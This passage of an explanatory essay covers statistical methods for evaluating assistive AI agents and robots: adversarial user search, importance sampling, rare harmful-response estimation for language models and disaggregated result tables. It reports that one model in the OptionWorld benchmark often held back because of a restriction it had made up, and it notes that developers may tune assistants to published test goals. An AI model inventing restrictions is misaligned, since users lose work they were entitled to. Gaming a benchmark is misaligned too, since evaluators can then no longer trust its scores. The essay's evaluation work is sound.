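But the raters were judging resemblance to a simulated user. The discriminator might classify the movements of someone with a tremor or a stiff shoulder as unnatural, which would make a failure with that person seem less important than it is. People with limited movement are among those most likely to need an assistive robot. He and colleagues recommend training on data from real people, and evaluators would have to make sure those people include the robot's intended users.

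The discriminator also has no memory, so it can recognise an odd posture but not an odd sequence of ordinary postures, such as repeatedly offering an arm and pulling it away.

These searches can also return the same failure many times. Nikolaidis uses *quality diversity* search, which looks for a varied collection of failures instead of only the worst one. For the itch-scratching robot, an evaluator could group scenarios by the person's speed and reach, then keep the most harmful scenario found in each group. He and his colleagues suggest that such methods could also make RIGID faster.

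### Estimating a failure rate from directed tests

RIGID doesn't estimate how often a failure will occur. A naturalness of 0.6 means the discriminator classifies 60% of an adversary's movements as the original user's, but real users might move that way every day or never. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

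Evaluators can get both from one set of tests if they know how much they have over-represented the risky situations. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, do this with *importance sampling*. Let $x$ be a situation, $p(x)$ its probability in ordinary use, $q(x)$ its probability in the test and $f(x)$ the chance that the agent fails in it. The failure rate in ordinary use is then

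$$p_{\text{fail}}=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)\right]$$

so each failure in the test counts in proportion to $p(x)/q(x)$.

Suppose a user reaches across the robot in 1% of episodes, and the robot fails in 5% of those episodes and in no others. Its failure rate is 1 in 2,000, so 1,000 random episodes have a 61% chance of including no failures. If the evaluator makes the user reach across in half of the 1,000 episodes, about 25 will fail. Each counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure, so the estimate is about 0.5 failures per 1,000 episodes, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about a seventh of what 1,000 random episodes would give, and random testing would need about 51,000 episodes to match it.

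It is hard to know which situations are risky before seeing many failures. Uesato and colleagues train a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often. In simulated driving and humanoid robot control, their approach found failures and estimated failure rates much faster than random testing. It works best if the final agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weaker versions. If training has removed those failures and left others, the predictor will select the wrong situations to test.

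The estimate is unbiased as long as every situation that can lead to failure has some chance of appearing in the test, but it can still be misleading in a typical run. Suppose the robot also fails in one of every 1,000 episodes where the user doesn't reach across, which makes the true failure rate about 1.5 per 1,000. The test has only 500 episodes without reaching, and there is a 61% chance that none of them will fail, which would leave the estimate at around 0.5 per 1,000, a third of the true rate. In the other runs the estimate will usually be too high, because each of these failures counts almost double.

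The standard error is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. In this example, the evaluator should have used only about 7% of the episodes for reaching, since most failures happen without reaching. Reserving a good share of the episodes for random testing is a sensible precaution.

An assistant's situation includes everything the user does, so the evaluator needs to know how likely each user behaviour is. A human model can provide those probabilities, but the result is the failure rate with that model. In long episodes, the estimate can also depend almost entirely on a few episodes with unusually large weights. If each of an adversary's 100 actions is 10% more likely under its own policy than under the original user's, the episode counts as only about 1/14,000 of an ordinary one.

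### Rare failures of language-model assistants

Language-model assistants have so many users that even very low failure rates matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a response that occurs once in a million messages would appear 2,500 times a day.

Their method estimates how often a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses at set points to group the unfinished ones by signals inside the model that help predict how they will end. It then copies responses in small, promising groups and drops some from large, ordinary ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so the copies don't inflate the estimate.

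For example, suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to become harmful. The method puts those two in one group and the other 98 in another, then gives each group 50 of the 100 places. The 50 responses in the promising group share its original weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If five of them are the only responses that end up harmful, the estimated probability of harm is 0.2%. Ordinary sampling of 100 responses would usually find none. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the responses are grouped, although poor grouping makes it less precise.

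Other methods change what the evaluator samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* learns which inputs are likely to cause errors and tests more of them, while *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples responses from a distribution in which harmful ones are more common. Both use importance sampling to correct for the change.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces a harmful response, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one among many more prompts. In tests on requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't predict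 failures for kinds of users missing from the test.

An evaluator may care more about finding failures than measuring their rate. A prompt that causes a failure in 10% of attempts will usually pass if it is tried only once. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore studies which prompts to try again after a first round of testing. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) aims to find the most serious failures of tool-using agents within a limited budget.

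Tests that search for failures can overstate how often users would encounter them. Suppose an assistant fails one of ten equally common tasks 20% of the time and never fails the others. An evaluator runs each task ten times, sees two failures on that task and runs it another 900 times. About 182 of the 1,000 episodes will fail, a rate of 18%. Averaging the failure rates of the ten tasks gives about 2%, which is the rate users would experience.

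## What to report alongside the mean

In the two-assistant example, Assistant A has the higher mean return but leaves everyone with goal 2 worse off than if they had worked alone. A results table can show both facts without becoming much longer. All the numbers in the table below are invented.

The test has 100 users, half with goal 1 and half with goal 2. Each half is split equally between experienced users and novices, which gives 25 users per stratum. Each user completes ten episodes alone, ten with A and ten with B, in varying order. In real use 90% of people have goal 1, so the overall figures give goal-1 results a weight of 90%. Unlike in the original example, scores vary between users with the same goal.

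| | User alone | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return (95% interval) | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 82.0 ± 2.0 | 79.5 ± 2.0 |
| Goal 1, experienced (45% of real use) | 75 | 92 (+17) | 78 (+3) |
| Goal 1, novices (45%) | 45 | 88 (+43) | 82 (+37) |
| Goal 2, experienced (5%) | 75 | 12 (−63) | 77 (+2) |
| Goal 2, novices (5%) | 45 | 8 (−37) | 73 (+28) |
| Fraction harmed | – | 10% | 18% |
| Average loss among users harmed | – | 50 | 5 |
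| Severe failures | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Lower-tail mean (worst 10%, by stratum) | 45 | 10 | 75 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would choose A. The two intervals overlap, but the same people used both assistants, so the evaluator should look at the difference between each person's two scores. Miller (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for language models that answer the same questions. If users' scores with A and B correlate at 0.5 within each stratum, A's lead is 2.5 ± 2.0 points. Treating the scores as if they came from different people would give 2.5 ± 2.8, an interval that includes zero.

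The results by goal rule out A unless there is a way to tell the two goals apart. If one question at the start reliably revealed the goal, a developer could use A for goal 1 and B for goal 2. The mean would then be 88.5 minus the penalty for asking.

In the results by user type, experienced users gain only 2 or 3 points from B. With 25 users per stratum, the interval is about 3.3 points either way, so B may not help them at all. Offering B only to novices would lower the mean from 79.5 to 78 and spare some experienced users a small loss.

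A looks better than B if we only compare the fraction of users harmed. B makes more people worse off, but they lose 5 points on average, and some of those losses are probably due to chance, while the users A harms lose 50. Reports should therefore give the size of the losses alongside the fraction harmed.

B's three severe failures are weak evidence that it is more dangerous than A, but a good reason to find their cause before release. Suppose all three involved novices with goal 1. That group makes up 250 of the 1,000 test episodes but 45% of real use, so the estimated rate of severe failures in real use is 0.54% (3/250 × 0.45), compared with 0.3% in the test.

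The last row matters most when a benchmark has hundreds of goals, too many to give each its own row. B raises the results of the worst-served 10% from 45 to 75, and A lowers them to 10.

### Choosing the strata

AI fairness researchers call this kind of reporting *disaggregated evaluation*. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) set out the choices involved, mostly with examples from face recognition. They distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for patterns worth testing later. They consider most of the well-known evaluations exploratory.

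A confirmatory hypothesis might be that assistant A leaves goal-2 users worse off than if they had worked alone. The evaluator has to name the strata and the measure before testing. A bad result in a stratum noticed afterwards is still useful, but the evaluator should label it exploratory and retest it.

Strata should also combine goals with user types, since a problem may affect only one combination. Barocas and colleagues describe the Gender Shades study, in which commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or darker-skinned people overall.

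Other differences between strata can mislead. If every novice in the test used a touchscreen and every experienced user had a joystick, the evaluator couldn't tell whether experience or the device caused a difference. Barocas and colleagues describe three remedies:

- Match the mix found in real use. This is the easiest option, but the touchscreen problem remains if novices really do prefer touchscreens.
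- Hold the other factor constant, for instance by giving everyone a joystick. A failure that occurs only with touchscreens would then go unnoticed.
- Test every combination. This supports the firmest conclusions and costs the most.

The imaginary test uses the third method for goals and experience. Each goal has the same share of novices, so a difference between the goals can't be due to experience.

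### Sampling rare goals and reweighting

If the mix of goals among the 100 users had matched real use, only ten users would have had goal 2. With a standard deviation of 8 points between users, the interval for goal 2 would then be nearly 6 points either way. Having 50 users with goal 2 narrows that to a little over 2 points, but widens the interval for the overall mean from ± 1.6 to ± 2.0.

The evaluator must then reweight the results to match real use, as in the table. Readers who expect a different mix of goals can use their own weights.

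Weights measured after people start using an assistant may hide its failures. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues of robots that people steer jointly with a program, gives the example of a robot that makes good coffee and terrible tea. Its user might settle for coffee more often. If half of A's goal-2 users switched to goal 1 for the same reason, goal 2's share would fall to 5% and A's mean would rise from 82 to 86. The assistant would be no better, and those users would have given up on what they wanted. It is safer to take the weights from requests people made before they had the assistant.

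### Users as the unit

The ± 2.0 in the table comes from the number of users, not the number of episodes. If stratum $i$ has weight $w_i$, $n_i$ users and a standard deviation of $s_i$ between users' average scores, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2s_i^2}{n_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{25}\left(2\times0.45^2+2\times0.05^2\right)}\approx1.02$$

and the 95% interval is about twice that either way. Treating all 1,000 episodes as independent would shrink the interval to about ± 1.0 if one person's scores vary with a standard deviation of 10.

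Miller found the same problem in language-model tests that ask several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test, the standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he didn't. On another reading test, RACE-H, the grouping changed the standard error by only 10%, so an evaluator can't know in advance how much it matters. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, which for an assistant would be "100 users, 1,000 episodes".

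Statistical models can account for this grouping. *LearnLM* (2024), an evaluation of AI tutors, used hierarchical regression because each participant playing a learner used each system several times. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, also recommends explicit models, which can separate the sources of variation in the scores. Barocas and colleagues consider such models well suited to repeated data from the same person, but warn that they often rely on strong assumptions.

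Intervals for small strata need extra care. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. Such intervals are likely to be unreliable for A's scores on goal 2, because there are few users and many of their scores are close to zero.

### False alarms

A longer table gives chance more opportunities to produce a striking result. Suppose an assistant has no effect in any of 20 strata, and the evaluator tests each one separately at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

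$$1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$$

The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each stratum has to pass at 0.25%. A difference then needs to be about three standard errors from zero instead of two. A's losses on goal 2 are more than 20 standard errors from zero, so they remain significant. B's gain of 3 points for experienced users wasn't significant even before the correction.

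A strict correction also makes moderate harm easier to miss. An evaluator who is only deciding which strata to retest can use the ordinary 5% level and save the correction for published claims.

Another option is to start with a single test of whether the strata differ at all. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) did this in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* for a program that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They compared a statistical model that included race, age and gender with one that left them out, and found that the program's accuracy differed between groups even after accounting for clinical differences.

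Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation between groups in how often the program missed patients who did return. But the intervals were so wide that they attribute this to the small samples and do not conclude that the groups fared equally well. Likewise, finding no significant difference in an assistant's performance between goals means little unless the intervals rule out a difference that would matter.

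### Partial pooling

Some strata will be tiny whatever the evaluator does. Herlihy and colleagues divided a test set of 5,000 patients into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten patients, and one of these, Hispanic women over 80, had only six.

*Partial pooling* steadies the estimates for such groups by moving each one towards the overall average. In a common version called empirical Bayes, the estimate for stratum $i$ is

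$$\hat\mu_i=\bar\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(Z_i-\bar\mu)$$

where $Z_i$ is the observed mean, $\bar\mu$ is the average over strata, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true means between strata and $\sigma_i^2$ is the squared standard error of $Z_i$. A stratum with plenty of data hardly moves. One with little data moves a long way.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 goals. The assistant's true mean is 80 on 49 of them and 10 on the last, which gives $\bar\mu=78.6$ and $\tau^2\approx96$. Four users attempt each goal, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20, so $\sigma_i^2=100$. If one of the ordinary goals has an observed mean of 60 by bad luck, pooling raises it to about 69, which cuts the error nearly in half. But if the failed goal has an observed mean of 10, pooling raises it to 45, which makes a complete failure look like mediocre service. With 100 users per goal, the pooled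 estimate for the failed goal would be about 13.

In repeated samples of the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that partial pooling gave much more accurate estimates than separate group averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method also uses what groups have in common, so that, for example, data on all women and all patients over 80 help to estimate the result for women over 80. The method's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

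*SureMap* (2024), a later method, also made its largest gains on small groups. Its tests included an alternative that gave every group the same pooled estimate, which worked best when data were extremely scarce but did badly on small groups. Someone evaluating an assistant can share information between goals in a similar way by describing each goal by its action and object, so that results for opening drawers inform the estimate for opening cupboards.

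These findings concern average accuracy over many groups, and a method can improve that average while its estimate for the one failed goal is badly wrong. The evaluator should therefore report the raw mean and the number of users next to the pooled estimate, and retest any stratum where the raw mean and the pooled estimate are far apart.

### What studies report now

Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control published from 2020 to 2024 in three leading robotics publications. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user study or only an informal demonstration. The larger studies had a median of ten participants, so many of them could easily miss a problem that affects one user in ten.

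The most common measure was the NASA task load index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Success rate, completion time, effort and tracking error were also common, and many papers invented measures for their own task. The review's main text doesn't count how many papers reported results by goal or by user. It calls for shared benchmarks, which are still rare in this field.

Recent assistant benchmarks each report some rows of the table. The Minecraft benchmark, MindZero's household test and InteractiveBench all include the user's result without an assistant. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents NeXUI, a benchmark for agents that operate websites for blind and visually impaired people. NeXUI scores success, safety, efficiency and explanation quality separately. In 43 of its 225 tasks, the agent must stop and ask for confirmation, such as before sending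 a payment. An agent that did everything else perfectly but never stopped would pass only 81% of tasks.

OptionWorld, the simulation of eight people's lives by Zhang and colleagues, shows that a breakdown can reveal differences between models with nearly the same total. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 208 of 576 attempts and Qwen3.8 Max in 206. But in 150 of those attempts only one of the two succeeded, Fable in 76 and Qwen in 74. Missing or unconnected information was the main problem in 46% of Fable's classified failures and 25% of Qwen's. Qwen more often held back because of a restriction it had made up.

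Among the five systems that ran in the same setup, tasks that involved the user's preferences, authorisation or several parties made up 18% of attempts but 61% of the cases in which the assistant took a suitable action in time and still didn't get the intended result.

Intervals are less common than they should be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI evaluation. It also argues for the mean over the median, which hides extreme results. Assistant A's median score, for example, would be close to 90.

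### Objections

More detailed reporting takes more work, but how much more depends on the test. In a simulated benchmark, the evaluator already has the score for every episode and only needs to group the scores. If the imaginary test used human participants and each episode lasted five minutes, it would take 250 hours of their time.

Large failures take far fewer participants to detect. Four novices with goal 2 would be enough to estimate A's effect on that stratum at roughly −37 ± 13 points. But the evaluator has to recruit people with the right goal, and Barocas and colleagues note that collecting new data directly from people is by far the most expensive way to build a test set.

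A long table also makes it harder to say which assistant is best. Evaluators who need a ranking can set limits in advance, exclude the assistants that exceed them, and rank the rest by mean return. For example, if no stratum may fall more than 5 points below its unassisted baseline, A is excluded and B remains. People will disagree about where to set the limit, but ranking by the mean alone is also a choice to set no limit.

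NeXUI counts a run as failed if the agent commits a critical safety violation, even if the agent finishes the task. This works well for common violations, but a single pass rate can hide rare ones just as the mean does, because B's three severe failures would lower it by at most 0.3 percentage points. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from NIST that readers barely notice differences between percentages close to 100. A count such as "three severe failures in 1,000 episodes" is harder to overlook than "99.7% safe".

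Evaluators could also choose strata that flatter their assistant. If they divided A's results by user type only, A would appear to help everybody, because experienced users would average 84 with A and 75 alone, and novices 80 with A and 45 alone. Registering the strata before the test makes this harder to do unnoticed, though an evaluator who already suspects a problem with goal 2 could register user types only. Publishing every episode's result, labelled by goal and user type, lets others regroup the results. After the news organisation ProPublica released the data from its evaluation of a tool that predicts reoffending, many researchers used the data to re-examine ProPublica's conclusions.

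Publishing such detail can expose people in small groups. A row about six users with a rare disability may let a colleague or neighbour recognise one of them. Evaluators often leave out small groups or merge them into "other", but that can hide the failures they are looking for. They could instead publish the merged row and let an independent reviewer see the separate ones. Gender Shades restricted its dataset to non-commercial research, which reduced the risk of misuse but also kept companies from using it to check their own products.

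Some people may not want to be classified, and Barocas and colleagues point out that a dataset recording group membership can itself do harm. When evaluators recruit participants directly, they can ask for consent, pay participants and let them describe themselves, but this puts more of the work on members of already disadvantaged groups.

Finally, developers may tune their assistants to the published strata. This is useful if it makes an assistant better at goal 2 in general, but the assistant may instead learn the particular test episodes. To guard against this, benchmark designers can publish the categories but keep the test goals secret and replace them regularly. OptionWorld already keeps its list of problems and success conditions in a private file, separate from the records that the assistant can search. Designers can also measure the tuning by releasing some goals and holding back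 others of the same kind. If an assistant scores 80 on the published goal-2 tasks and 55 on equally hard private ones, the 25-point gap comes from tuning to the published tasks.
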